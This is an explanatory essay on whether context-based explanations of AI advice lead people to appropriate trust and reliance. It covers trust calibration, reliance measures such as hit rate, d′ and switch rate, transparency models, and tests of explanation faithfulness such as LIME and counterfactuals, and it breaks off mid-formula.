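# Explaining AI decisions in terms of context, and whether this leads people to trust AI appropriately

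## What appropriate trust and context mean, and how reliance is measured

Many AI systems give advice that a person can accept or refuse, such as a diagnosis, a route, or a forecast that a student will drop out. Designers often attach a reason to the advice. One common kind, called a contextual explanation, cites something in the situation, such as an earlier illness or the weather on a road. The hope is that people who know why a system gave its advice will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction have tested versions of this idea for decades, first on autopilots and alarms and later on AI.

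Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI, reliance is acting on its advice, and trustworthiness is a property of the AI itself. Suppose a dispatcher has to send a supply boat to an island by one of two routes. A planning aid recommends the western route and displays a reason: "dense fog ahead" on the eastern one. The dispatcher trusts the aid if she feels confident that it will help her get the boat there safely, and she relies on it if she sends the boat west on its advice. The aid is trustworthy if it picks the better route in this kind of weather and for this kind of boat, whatever she feels about it. The three don't always occur together. She may distrust the aid but follow it because she has no other forecast, and a trustworthy aid may go unused.

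Mentioning the fog may have helped the dispatcher judge the aid's advice. For example, if she knows that fog on the eastern side usually lifts by nine and the boat leaves at ten, she can overrule the aid. Or the reason may have seemed sensible and made her more likely to agree than a bare recommendation would have, whether or not the western route was better. When the aid is right, she sends the boat west in either case. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to observe many decisions, including some where the aid is wrong, and count her responses to right and wrong advice separately.

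### Trust that matches the system

Much of the research starts from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See published when the systems in question were autopilots, process controllers and navigation aids. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because a dispatcher who could see all of both routes would not need trust, and one with nothing at stake would have no reason to care whether the system helped.

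Their examples include both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and so lost their potential benefits.

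Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that comes from beliefs about a system, such as the belief that it has been right all week. Trust leads to an intention to rely on the system, which may or may not result in action. Other factors affect the intention and the action. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. So reliance can change while trust stays the same, and an explanation can raise trust without changing what people do.

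On this account, trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, a match called calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A dispatcher's trust has poor resolution if it barely changes between an aid that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Trust can also be specific to a function or a time. Lee and See call it functional specificity if the dispatcher trusts the aid's distances but doubts its weather reports, and temporal specificity if she trusts it less on mornings when its weather data are old.

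Contextual explanations can help most with temporal specificity, because what a system can do changes with the conditions. Lee and See point out that bad weather can degrade automation so much that relying on it is a mistake. People are slow to learn this from experience. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault kept lowering trust for some time after it occurred, and trust recovered only gradually once the fault was gone. A dispatcher who learns only from outcomes will therefore be late to adjust her trust when the weather changes. A display that names the conditions could prevent this delay, provided she knows how they affect the aid, so Lee and See advise designers to show how a system's past performance depends on the situation.

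Lee and See sort the information a person needs to get the match right into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably it reaches the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The fog message is mostly about process, since it gives one consideration behind the recommendation. It leaves out how often the aid has been right on foggy days (performance) and whether its designers meant it to save fuel or to protect crews (purpose).

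People fill such gaps by inferring good performance from a process that looks sensible, or a suitable process from a known purpose. Lee and See think designs should make these inferences easy, because they can help people's trust more closely match what a system can do. But a dispatcher who reasons this way can also come to think better of the whole aid because of one reasonable sentence about fog.

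Some of the evidence in the review supports that worry. Trust tended to rise when a display gave concrete details in a consistent and orderly way, and in many studies it depended on surface features with no obvious link to what the system could do. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. An explanation such as "Dense fog ahead" also gives a concrete detail. But detail can also help people judge which information to rely on. When experimenters used brightness to show how reliable each of several information sources was, participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to rely on it.

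### Context, and awareness of a situation

"Context" is a looser word than "trust". Early writers on computing defined it by listing examples (location, nearby people and objects) or by offering synonyms such as "environment", but neither method helps a designer decide whether a new kind of information counts. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) instead defines context as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object that is relevant to the interaction between a user and a program, including the user and the program themselves. The paper's example is an indoor electronic tour guide. The presence of other people is context for the guide because a visitor with companions may want to see different things, but the weather is not, because it makes no difference indoors.

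By the same test, the fog, a broken radar on the boat, and a captain who has never sailed the western route are all context for the planning aid. For the study of advice, the useful part of Dey's idea is that context consists of the facts about a particular situation, including the people in it, that bear on the decision. A contextual explanation offers some of those facts as reasons. A tailored explanation is worded to fit the background or circumstances of the person who receives it. If the aid gave a trainee the fog message in plainer language, the wording would be tailored but the reason would be the same.

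Dey calls a system context-aware if it uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task. Such a system doesn't necessarily report which context it used. For example, a navigation aid may use fog, tide and traffic to reach a decision but display none of them. It may also display fog when the decision depended only on distance. That explanation would be plausible (it sounds right) but not faithful (it doesn't accurately report what drove the decision).

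How much a contextual explanation gives a person also depends on which level of situation awareness it supports. The usual definition of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's from 1988, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses as the basis for its chapter on the subject. Endsley distinguishes three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. "Dense fog ahead" helps the dispatcher perceive the situation, but she has to work out for herself what the fog means (half speed, and so missing the tide) and what will happen next (it should lift by nine). With a message such as "fog will delay arrival by two hours", she would have less to work out. She would also have to take more on trust, since she can check for fog with a phone call but cannot check a forecast of delay so easily.

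The National Academies committee applies the idea of situation awareness to the AI system as well as to the world. Someone who oversees a system needs to know its status, what information it has, and how it is likely to perform next. People and AI systems draw on different sensors and sources, and the committee expects their pictures of a situation to differ often. For example, the aid may be working from a satellite image taken at midnight. Giving fog as the reason for "go west" lets the dispatcher compare the aid's information with the clear air outside, which the instruction alone would not. The committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence for keeping people informed about their surroundings, but a person can know a situation well and still be poor at spotting bad advice about it.

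### Why trust ratings and agreement rates are not enough

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation helps is to ask people how much they trust the system. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) checked how closely the answers match behaviour. They asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and judge whether each of 15 students was on course to graduate or likely to drop out. An AI system (in fact a simulation) predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four of them. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire, and their scores correlated only weakly with how often they had agreed with the system.

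Other work gives reasons to expect this. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending, after a bad experience with it, but still bases sentences on it, because there is no alternative or to shift some of the responsibility. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can also make people's reliance differ from their trust, so that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) puts it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than the comparison group (53.4% against 18.7%, in a condition with constant reliability), although a naive reading of the scale would predict the opposite.

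Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with behaviour, they would not show whether trust is appropriate. A high rating is appropriate only if the system is good, and a single rating of the whole system cannot show whether the person caught the four wrong predictions.

So researchers turned to behaviour, and the obvious measure was the agreement rate, which is how often people follow the advice. An example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows the problem with this measure. An AI system makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, each about a choice between two options, so overriding wrong advice gives the right answer. A person who follows all ten is right seven times, and one who overrides all ten is right three times. If a person follows only the seven good recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the seven they follow include all three bad ones, they override three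 good recommendations and make only four right decisions. Someone who picked the seven at random would be right 5.8 times on average. The same 70% agreement rate can therefore mean anything from four to ten right decisions, when tossing a coin for each decision would average five.

Counting correct decisions only partly solves the problem of measuring appropriate reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues define final accuracy as the share of all decisions in which the person followed correct advice plus the share in which they overrode incorrect advice. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy by making people follow more advice, both correct and incorrect, as long as most of the advice is correct.

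### Separating right advice from wrong

The remedy is to measure reliance separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from human-computer interaction, Liao defines the standard measures as conditional probabilities. When the advice is right, the hit rate, H, is the share of cases in which the person accepts it, and under-reliance is the remaining share, 1 − H. When the advice is wrong, over-reliance, F, is the share of cases in which the person accepts it, and the correct rejection rate, 1 − F, is the share in which they reject it. Reliance is perfectly appropriate when H = 1 and F = 0.

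It takes both numbers to describe a person. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, and someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people tell a signal from noise, turns the pair into two other numbers that answer the fog question more directly:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the person, who accepts it if it seems sound enough to pass some threshold. Right advice seems sounder than wrong advice on average, but the two overlap considerably. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong.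 Bias, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the person leans neither way and negative when they lean towards agreeing.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An AI aid recommends one of two plans in each of 100 cases and is right in 75. Without an explanation, a person accepts 80% of its right recommendations (60 of 75) and 40% of its wrong ones (10 of 25). She rejects the other 15 wrong recommendations, so she chooses the right plan in 75 cases. Two explanations, A and B, change her behaviour in different ways.

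| | H | F | Advice followed (of 100) | Decisions right (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70 | 75 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Explanation A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 79 | 84 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Explanation B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 84 | 79 | 1.15 | −0.83 |

With explanation A, she accepts nine more pieces of right advice and no more wrong advice. She becomes somewhat more inclined to agree, but most of the gain comes from being better at telling right advice from wrong. With explanation B, she accepts the same nine extra pieces of right advice, but also five more pieces of wrong advice. Her score still rises from 75 to 79, so B would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But her sensitivity hardly changes, and the improvement comes almost entirely from agreeing more often with an aid that is usually right.

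Under the normal model behind d′, a person whose sensitivity stayed the same as without an explanation could, by agreeing more often, be right at most between 78 and 79 times in 100. That is about her accuracy with B, so more agreement could not by itself raise her accuracy to 84 in 100.

B also passes a test that many researchers regard as demanding. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term complementarity for cases where decisions made with a person involved are better than the system's decisions alone. The aid alone is right 75 times, so B, at 79, achieves complementarity with almost no improvement in judging the advice.

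B leads to four more right decisions in 100 than no explanation when the aid is right in 75% of cases, but it can do harm when the aid is less reliable. Suppose the aid is right only half the time in unfamiliar conditions, and the person still accepts the same shares of right and wrong advice. She is then right 70 times in 100 without an explanation, 76 times with A, and 66 times with B. B does harm whenever the aid's reliability is below 62.5%. It can also do harm at 75%, because it leads her to refuse nine fewer good plans but accept five more bad ones than she would without an explanation. The overall effect is harmful if accepting a bad plan is more than 1.8 times as harmful as refusing a good one, which is plausible in medicine or at sea.

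A simple model of choice in Liao's talk helps explain why some explanations produce B's pattern. Let Pm be a person's estimate of the probability that the machine is right in a given case, Ph their estimate of the probability that they themselves would be right, R the reward for a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of relying on the machine is Pm·R − (1 − Pm)·L, and the expected value of deciding alone is Ph·R − (1 − Ph)·L. The difference is (Pm − Ph)(R + L), so the person should rely on the machine whenever Pm is greater than Ph. An explanation that raises Pm in every case, because it makes the system look competent, produces B's pattern. To produce A's pattern, an explanation has to raise Pm when the advice is right and leave it unchanged when the advice is wrong. A contextual explanation can also change Ph, as when the dispatcher learns about the fog and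 so knows more about the routes herself.

These measures require a fair number of cases with wrong advice, but experiments often have few. With four wrong predictions, as in the student study, a participant's F can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Averages over 300 people are much more stable than one person's score.

### What the person would have decided alone

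There is a further ambiguity in the hit rate. If the dispatcher would have chosen the western route anyway, her agreement with the aid is no evidence that she relied on it. For this reason, as Eckhardt and colleagues explain, some researchers accept only disagreements as evidence. They have the person decide alone, then show the advice, then allow a change of mind. The share of decisions that the person changes is the switch rate (some authors count only the cases in which the advice contradicted the initial choice). For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

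(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the dispatcher expects the trip to take ten hours, the aid predicts six, and she settles on seven, the weight is (7 − 10)/(6 − 10), or 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the aid's prediction. The weight does not measure whether moving was wise.

Two newer measures also take into account the person's initial decision. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their initial decision was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their initial decision when it was right and the advice is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the simpler approach, which looks only at the advice and the final decision, and ten used the relative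 measures. The remaining two took what the reviewers call the dominance view, which considers whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person.

The choice of measure can change how the same behaviour is classified. Suppose a person is wrong at first, the aid is also wrong, and the person stays wrong. The simpler approach counts this as over-reliance, while the relative measures exclude it because the advice changed nothing. This makes the relative measures more precise, but they exclude every case in which the person and the aid agreed from the start, including that of a dispatcher who might have caught her own mistake if the aid had not confirmed it.

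Asking for an initial decision has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings people never decide alone before the advice arrives, and that someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it. Spillner and colleagues compared procedures with and without an initial decision, and found that asking for one raised over-reliance, although researchers had hoped it would make people think harder and accept less wrong advice. Explanations increased reported trust only among people who had decided alone first. Whether a study finds that explanations raise trust may therefore depend partly on the procedure, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for an initial decision.

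The evidence in the same review is uneven in other ways. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Measuring over-reliance alone can mislead in the opposite direction from accuracy, because a message that frightened people into refusing all advice would score perfectly. The participants in 20 of the experiments were lay people or crowd workers, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated system. A dispatcher who has worked the same water for twenty years may treat a fog report quite differently from someone recruited online.

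All of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. Both assumptions are harder to apply to conversational AI. A person who asks a language model for a draft may use all of it, keep two paragraphs and edit them, or take only an idea. Liao points out that researchers have no general way to score such partial use without tracking everything the person does. Deciding what counts as good output is even harder. When a job applicant has a model write a cover letter, to use Liao's example, the applicant wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be true, and the other applicants want a fair contest. H and F can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have used these measures mostly on classification tasks, which have known answers.

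## What an explanation in terms of context contains

"Dense fog ahead" is one of several things the planning aid could show the dispatcher. To compare them, suppose the aid recommends whichever route gets the boat to the island sooner. The eastern route is 24 nautical miles long and the western one is 36. The boat makes 12 knots in clear air, and the aid assumes 6 knots wherever visibility is below one kilometre. A satellite image from midnight shows visibility of 400 metres along the whole eastern route and clear air along the western one. For a 10 a.m. departure, the aid calculates an arrival at 2 p.m. by the eastern route and 1 p.m. by the western, so it recommends the western route.

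| Content | What the aid could display |
|---|---|
| What it sensed | Visibility 400 m on the eastern route, from a satellite image at midnight |
| Why it recommends west | Fog halves the boat's speed on the eastern route |
| Why it does not recommend east | East is 12 miles shorter, but the boat would arrive an hour later |
| What would have changed the decision | Fog over less than half of the eastern route |
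| What it expects to happen | Arrival at 13:00 by the western route, 14:00 by the eastern |
| What it does not know | Visibility since midnight; whether the captain has sailed the western route |

The first entry gives the dispatcher something to check, because a midnight image is poor evidence about the weather at ten. She learns from the fourth how much she needs to find out. If someone on the coast reports that the fog has cleared from two thirds of the eastern route, she can send the boat that way without waiting for the rest to clear, because the boat would arrive at 12:40.

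The aid's rule, however, never uses the captain's experience, so the dispatcher could study every step of the calculation without finding any sign that it was missing. Somebody has to think of the omission and state it in the display.

### What a system cannot sense

The case for showing people such things goes back to early context-aware systems, which sensed where people or devices were and acted on that information. In 2001, Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that these systems could never sense everything that mattered. In their opening example, a person is dictating a document in a building whose system can locate people and connect calls, and someone elsewhere in the building wants to reach her. Whether the system should put the call through may depend on her mood, her relationship with the caller, or whether the document is her resignation letter. Sensors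 cannot reliably detect these things, and people are poor at keeping a status setting up to date. So she has to make the decision herself, and she can do that only if she understands what the system would do.

An explanation sometimes needs very little information. A thermostat cannot detect that a room feels too hot to someone who has just been jogging, but it displays the temperature it is set to reach. If that setting is reasonable and the room is still sweltering, the owner can work out that the cooling has failed.

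Bellotti and Edwards use the word intelligibility for what the thermostat has. They want context-aware systems to show people "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". How a system knows something is easy to neglect. For instance, when a conference system starts sharing notes between people who are near each other, users may want to know whether it detects nearness by infrared, which needs a line of sight, or by radio, which does not. They also want accountability, which means that a system passing information between people should reveal who is doing what with it.

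The essay proposes varying the person's involvement with the system's degree of doubt, since a system that explained everything and kept asking for permission would be unbearable. If the system has only slight doubt about what the person wants, it can act, provided she can easily correct it. If it has significant doubt, it should ask her to confirm, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should only offer the options.

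The way software is built can also make decisions hard to explain. Bellotti and Edwards were responding to a software framework by Dey (whose definition of context appeared earlier) and two colleagues, which separated the components that sense and interpret context from the applications that use the results. An application built this way might receive the message "eastern route unsuitable" without any mention of fog, and so be unable to tell the user why the route was unsuitable. Designers who want explanations therefore have to plan for them when they build the sensing and inference components.

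Bellotti and Edwards also predicted that systems relying on elaborate machine interpretation of simple context data would fail. That prediction looks wrong now that such systems are in everyday use. But their argument for showing the inputs still holds, because even a system that interprets its data very well lacks any facts that only the dispatcher knows.

### The questions people ask

Dey later worked on the problem himself, with Brian Lim. By then a few applications could explain their actions, but they answered only a few questions. One email sorter could explain why it had taken one action and not another. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* cites Lim and Dey's earlier finding that people ask a wider range of questions. The two had already built the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that automatically answers eight types of question, and they added a ninth type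 for Laκsa, a phone application.

Five of the nine questions correspond to entries in the table: what the current value is, why the system inferred it, why it did not infer another, which inputs it used, and how certain it is. Another asks which other values are possible, and another what the terms mean. Of the remaining two, a "how to" question asks which conditions would lead to a given outcome (when would the aid recommend east?), and a "what if" question asks what would result from given conditions (what if the fog covered only a third of the route?). None of the nine asks what will happen after the decision, which is a natural omission for an application that classifies the present but a serious one for an aid that recommends a boat's route.

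Laκsa shares a person's availability with family, friends and coworkers. It infers availability from the person's location, movement and surrounding sound, the phone's ringer setting, the calendar, and who is asking. If the phone rings loudly in a library, its owner can look up why it did.

Full answers would have overwhelmed most users, so Lim and Dey shortened them and used simpler terms. They renamed "spectral entropy", a property of sound, "pitch pureness", and left some sound features out of the display. Users could ask "what if" only about availability itself, because the answer to a question like "what if the entropy were higher?" would be of little use to them. Even so, some participants in a trial on a university campus had difficulty with the explanations, either because they lacked background knowledge or because of how they approached the problem.

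The type of explanation also affects what people learn. In an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), more than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation, then took a test of their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and stronger trust. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to poorer understanding, although performance was still adequate. These results don't show whether the extra trust was appropriate.

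The question "How certain is it?" can refer to a measurement or to a conclusion. For a person's place, Laκsa gives the likely error in metres, which describes the measurement, and the number of wireless access points it detected. For motion and sound it gives a percentage, which describes confidence in a conclusion. A system can measure precisely and still draw a doubtful conclusion. For example, the planning aid might measure the visibility at midnight to within ten metres but predict the visibility at ten o'clock with very little confidence.

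The same two researchers ran a large controlled study of two applications, one that sensed location and one that sensed sound, and varied how certain the applications were. Explanations helped when certainty was high, but they damaged people's impressions of an application that behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. That lower opinion may be well calibrated, because an application that is right today with 55% certainty will often be wrong. But if people go on to reject its good advice, they will be right less often.

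### Levels of transparency

Researchers working for the US Army produced a similar list while trying to help soldiers supervise robots and planning software, which they call agents. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the SAT model, which specifies what an agent must show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

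At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the planning aid, these would be the boat's position, the aim of arriving as early as possible, and the western route drawn on a map. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions of what will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

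The SAT levels concern the agent, whereas Endsley's concern a person's grasp of a situation as a whole. "Dense fog ahead" is at Endsley's lowest level but at level 2 of the SAT model, because it is the aid's reason for going west. The SAT levels are also independent of one another. In Endsley's model, projection depends on comprehension, but Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, not the reasoning.

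A display can show much of this in pictures instead of text. In one design for controlling several unmanned vehicles, the size of each icon shows how soon that vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well it is equipped for the task. An operator can see why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another display coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell as the information aged. A satellite image taken at midnight might be yellow by ten in the morning.

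The boundaries between the model's levels are not always clear. Chen and colleagues list a history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They also split ignorance between the two levels. If a robot has to cross open ground and lacks data on where it could take cover, they put the missing data under level 2 and uncertainty about the outcome under level 3. Neither level has an obvious place for information that the designers never gave the agent the means to consider, such as the captain's experience.

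The 2014 report aims for appropriate reliance, which it too describes in terms of hits and correct rejections. It states that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", since showing more about an unreliable agent ought to lower trust.

A message can also contain the right information and still fail to convey it. In a series of convoy simulations, researchers gave operators route advice in three forms. The first was only a notice that the software recommended a change, the second added a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and the third also gave the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The dispatcher needs to know how old a fog report is, but "1 hour" could also mean that the fog is an hour away or will last an hour. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*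 that operators may have found this ambiguous.

The main purpose of the 2018 paper was to extend the SAT model to two-way communication. In the original version, the agent shows its goals, reasoning and projections, and the person accepts or overrides the plan. In the new version, the person can also correct any of the three, and the agent shows its model of her tasks, its own tasks and their shared tasks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of an operator who sees a plan based on three constraints and knows from intelligence reports that one is unimportant. She can tell the agent to ignore it and ask for a new plan, but only if the agent has shown her the constraint.

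The dispatcher could do the same by entering that the fog will lift by nine. The aid would then change its estimated arrival by the eastern route to noon and recommend going east. This is more useful than only letting her accept or reject the recommendation, but it makes reliance harder to score, because she has rejected one recommendation and accepted another that depends on her own information. If she is wrong about the fog, the new recommendation will be based on her mistake, and she may take it as independent confirmation.

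When the paper appeared, two-way communication was still mostly a proposal. The display for a simulated supply-carrying robot showed the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing, but did not yet have controls for changing the robot's priorities. For the planning software, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested a chat box, which would require either extensive operator training or software that could interpret ordinary language well. Language models have since made most of that training unnecessary.

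### How systems produce explanations

The simplest method is to trace the rules. If a system decides by explicit rules, software can record which ones applied and print them in order. For the aid, the trace would list the visibility of 400 metres, then the speed of 6 knots, the arrival at two o'clock and the comparison with one o'clock. Laκsa explains availability this way, listing the conditions that held and putting alternative reasons on separate tabs.

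A trace can accurately record a program's calculation and still be wrong about the world. For example, the aid's trace would still be a correct record if the fog it assumed had lifted at three in the morning. A trace also doesn't justify the rules in it, such as the assumption that boats go at half speed when visibility is below one kilometre. Long traces need shortening too, and whoever shortens them decides what counts as the reason. "Fog" and "we assume 6 knots in fog" come from the same trace, but only the second would prompt a dispatcher to object that this boat has good radar and can go faster.

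Systems that learn from data may have no such rules to print. To recognise sounds, Laκsa uses a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical method that treats each feature of a recording as a separate piece of evidence. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, such as the share of silence or the fluctuation in pitch, the classifier weighs talking against music by adding up logarithms:

log [P(talking | x) / P(music | x)] = log [P(talking) / P(music)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | talking) / P(xᵢ | music)]

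The first term on the right is how common talking is compared with music, before the classifier processes any sound. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one feature, positive for talking and negative for music. Lim and Dey draw these terms as bars. In their example, only the fluctuation in pitch is evidence for talking, while volume, periods of silence and most of the other features are evidence for music, so the application infers music.

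For this kind of model the bars can reproduce the calculation exactly, though Laκsa's display groups the most technical features together as "hidden". They also reproduce its faults. Naive Bayes assumes that, for a given type of sound, the features are independent of each other. When two features measure nearly the same thing, it therefore counts the same evidence twice, and the user sees two reasons where there is really one. Many newer AI models do not add up a separate contribution from each feature, and methods such as LIME can only approximate each feature's influence on them.

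Another approach is to search for a counterfactual, meaning a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. If x stands for the facts of the case and f(x) for the recommendation, the software looks for altered facts x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the change. The software only has to run the system repeatedly on altered inputs, so the method works even when nobody can follow the system's internal calculations.

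Choosing a counterfactual is difficult because there are usually many. The aid would have recommended east if visibility had been one kilometre, if the fog had covered less than half of the route, or if the boat could make more than 8 knots in fog. Which change is smallest depends on how the designer weighs 600 metres of visibility against 2 knots of speed, and there is no natural way to compare them. All three counterfactuals are true, but the first two direct the dispatcher's attention to the weather and the last to the boat. A careless search can also return a counterfactual that is true but useless, such as that the aid would have chosen east if the western route were 49 miles long. A counterfactual also describes only how the recommendation would change and doesn't guarantee what would happen at sea.

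Language models can put any of these results into fluent prose and answer follow-up questions about them. How reliable the prose is depends on what information the model was given. If it only reworded the trace, the likely errors are omissions and shifts in meaning, such as dropping the time of the satellite image or turning "slower" into "unsafe". If it received only the situation and the recommendation, it has to supply a reason that fits, which may be plausible without being faithful. In some systems the language model also makes the decision, and its explanation is more generated text that may not match the computation behind the decision. The dispatcher would see a similar sentence about fog in all of these cases.

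### What users say they want

When asked in the abstract, people say they want most of these kinds of information. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 179 students on online degree programmes about systems that use personal data to make recommendations. Drzyzga presented the paper at a conference in 2023, so the survey dates from 2023 or earlier. The students rated the importance of twelve features on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation of the criteria that led to a result had a median rating of 5, the highest of the twelve. "Context-related explanations" had a median of 4, and the lowest rating was 1.

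The item behind the second figure gave improving the result and operating the system as examples, so students may have been thinking of help with whatever they were doing at the time rather than contextual explanations. The item about criteria, which was the more popular of the two, is closer to a message such as "dense fog ahead".

Students also gave a median rating of 4 to adding information that the system lacked and to asking follow-up questions, which somewhat supports two-way communication. But ten of the twelve features had a median of 4, so the ratings give a designer little help in choosing among them. Students rated only one feature lower, giving a median of 3 to the result matching their own assessment of themselves. The students were not using an actual system, and asking for another explanation took them no effort. Lim and Dey, who were designing for people going about their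 day, expected users to have little attention to spare for technical detail.

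## Whether the explanation is true of the system, and what a true one shows

A reason such as fog could justify trusting the planning aid beyond a single trip. If the aid recommends the western route because fog slows the boat, it should also recommend west on the next foggy morning and east on a clear one. An aid that based its recommendations on something unrelated to travel time would choose the right route on those mornings only by luck. So a dispatcher who has seen the aid give good reasons for weeks has some grounds to expect good decisions in conditions she has never seen it handle.

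Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin make a similar argument in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In their example, software diagnoses flu and highlights the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge whether those are good reasons. They also cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. Someone looking only at the predictions would struggle to notice that a model was using the ID number, but it would stand out in a list of reasons.

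The argument depends on four premises:

- **Faithfulness:** the features in the explanation are the ones that drove the decision.
- **Relevance:** those features are the ones that ought to drive it.
- **Transfer:** a system that uses them well in familiar cases will also do so in new ones.
- **Aims:** the system is pursuing what the person wants.

### Change the fact, then see whether the decision changes

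One can test whether the fog message is faithful by clearing the fog and running the aid again. The aid described earlier would then recommend east, so the fog did determine its decision. Any display that prints the system's actual calculation will necessarily pass this test.

Suppose a second aid displays the same message but learned to choose routes from a log of past crossings. It still recommends west if the fog is cleared, but recommends east if the month is changed from January to June, because the dispatchers in the log usually chose west in winter. Its explanation is plausible, since there is fog on the eastern route and fog is a sensible reason to avoid it, but it is not faithful, because the aid based its choice on the season, which is not in the message.

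The dispatcher could use this aid for a long time without finding out that it doesn't go by fog. Suppose the log covers 100 crossings, 45 in winter and 55 in summer, with fog on 40 of the winter crossings and five of the summer ones. Someone who believed that the aid went by fog would predict its recommendation correctly 90 times. They would be wrong on the five clear winter crossings, when it sends the boat the long way round unnecessarily, and on the five foggy summer crossings, when it sends the boat into the fog.

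A tester who changes only one fact can wrongly conclude that a true reason was false. Suppose a dredger also blocks the eastern harbour until two o'clock. Clearing the fog would not change the first aid's recommendation, because the boat would still have to wait for the dredger. Removing the dredger would not change it either, because the fog would still delay the boat until two. The aid would recommend east only if both were gone.

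Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 30 responses before and after each change. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and given 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9, as the names suggest. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

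### LIME, and a classifier that looked for snow

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many such changes and summarises the results. It divides a case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies with random parts removed and runs the classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) on each one. Finally, it fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original. The parts with the largest weights become the explanation. In symbols, the explanation of case x is

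ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

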